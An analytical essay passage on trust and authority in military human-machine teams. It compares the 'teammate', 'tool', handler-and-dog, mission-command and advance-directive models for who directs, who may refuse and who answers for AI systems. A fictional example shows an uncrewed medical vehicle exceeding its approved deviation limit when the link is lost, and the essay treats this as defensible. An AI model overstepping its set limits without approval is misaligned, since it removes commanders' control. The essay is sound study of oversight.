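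### Whether trust needs inequality

 

In *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here*, chapter 27 of the collection *To Boldly Go*, Konaev argues that people trust intelligent machines only while people stay in charge, whereas inequality damages trust within human teams. If so, lessons from good human teams could mislead the designers of human-machine teams.

Konaev supports the half of this claim about machines with science fiction, such as the *Terminator* films, in which people lose control of a defence network and disaster follows. These stories show what audiences fear, but they aren't evidence of how operators behave. She supports the half about people with research on matters such as unequal pay in sports teams and the exclusion of ethnic groups from armies. But being outranked isn't the same as being treated unfairly, and soldiers often trust their officers.

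*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that offers better evidence for the machine half. US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the humans. Willingness to deploy is only a rough sign of trust, but the result suggests that future officers care who is in charge.

That counts against the fifth premise as a claim about authority. No experiment described here found that the word "teammate" made people forget who commands. The premise has more support as a claim about responsibility, because some managers checked less and accepted less accountability when the label was "AI employee". But the effect did not appear on average, and nobody has shown it in soldiers. Researchers could test it directly by telling some battle managers that a faulty plan came from a "planning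 tool" and others that it came from an "AI teammate".

### Tool, dog or subordinate

Even a small risk that a word misleads is a reason to replace it if a better one exists. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), prefers terms such as "supertool". He argues that the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do differently, and that it obscures the responsibility of designers and operators. He also rejects the idea that more automation must mean less human control. For example, a phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the user still decides what to photograph and when.

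The Air Force's drones partly fit this description, since software flies them and a person decides whether to release weapons. The comparison fails when time is short, because a pilot with 20 seconds to check three targets can't try again as a photographer can. "Tool" also suggests something passive, which is misleading for software that influences what its user considers by ranking 300 plans.

Wood compares the operator to the handler of a military dog. A handler can't see into the dog's mind, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood therefore wants handlers to take part in an AI system's training, try to trick it, and help investigate its failures. Under this proposal, if an officer orders a strike and a named handler thinks the system would endanger too many civilians, the handler has both a reason and a duty to refuse and halt it.

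Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. A fault in networked software can spread to many machines at once, and soldiers shouldn't risk their lives for a replaceable drone as they might for a dog. The analogy is also harder to apply at scale. A handler may spend months with one dog, but a pilot may direct several drones, receive another mid-mission and find that an update has changed them all overnight. It would be unfair to hold that pilot responsible as a handler if the pilot lacks the familiarity that justifies the role. Wood also keeps the disputed word, and says handlers should view the systems as teammates whether or not the systems are really agents.

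Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", which extends mission command to machines. In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any deviation that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle can't get its message through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves only afterwards.

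Waiting could have killed the soldier, so the choice seems sensible. A drone that exceeded its limits to attack would be much harder to defend. Hepworth and colleagues say that humans remain accountable, but they also place accountability "at the gestalt level of a military unit", which might leave no particular person answerable. They accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, yet suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank, which could influence blame as the stars did.

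Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, is credited with a different version of the idea, modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later can't decide. In an "advance control directive", people would authorize a system's future actions after studying it in simulations, slowed down for fast systems and sped up for slow ones. Such a directive could specify that approval to fire expires when the data link fails, which the Air Force's published rule leaves unsettled. The medical comparison is imperfect because patients decide about their own bodies, while a military directive mostly affects other people.

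| Model | Who directs | Who can refuse | Who answers | What the name can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate | The word doesn't specify | The word doesn't specify | The word doesn't specify | Differences in authority |
| Supervised tool | The operator | The operator | Operators and designers | The software's influence on the operator |
| Handler and dog (Wood) | An officer, through the handler | The handler | Mainly the handler | The supplier, and faults shared by many machines |
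| Mission command (Hepworth and colleagues) | The commander | The commander, who can reject the machine's plans | The commander or the unit | That this "subordinate" can't answer for its choices |
| Advance directive (Devitt) | The people who authorize it | Those people, before deployment | Those people | Situations they didn't foresee |

The handler model is the clearest about who may refuse, and the advance directive is the most useful when nobody can reach the machine. An armed force could combine them by requiring a handler's agreement before a directive takes effect. For reports and public statements, Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends more operational language. A reader learns more from "The pilot approved the target at noon, the link failed a minute later and the drone did not fire" than from any of these names.
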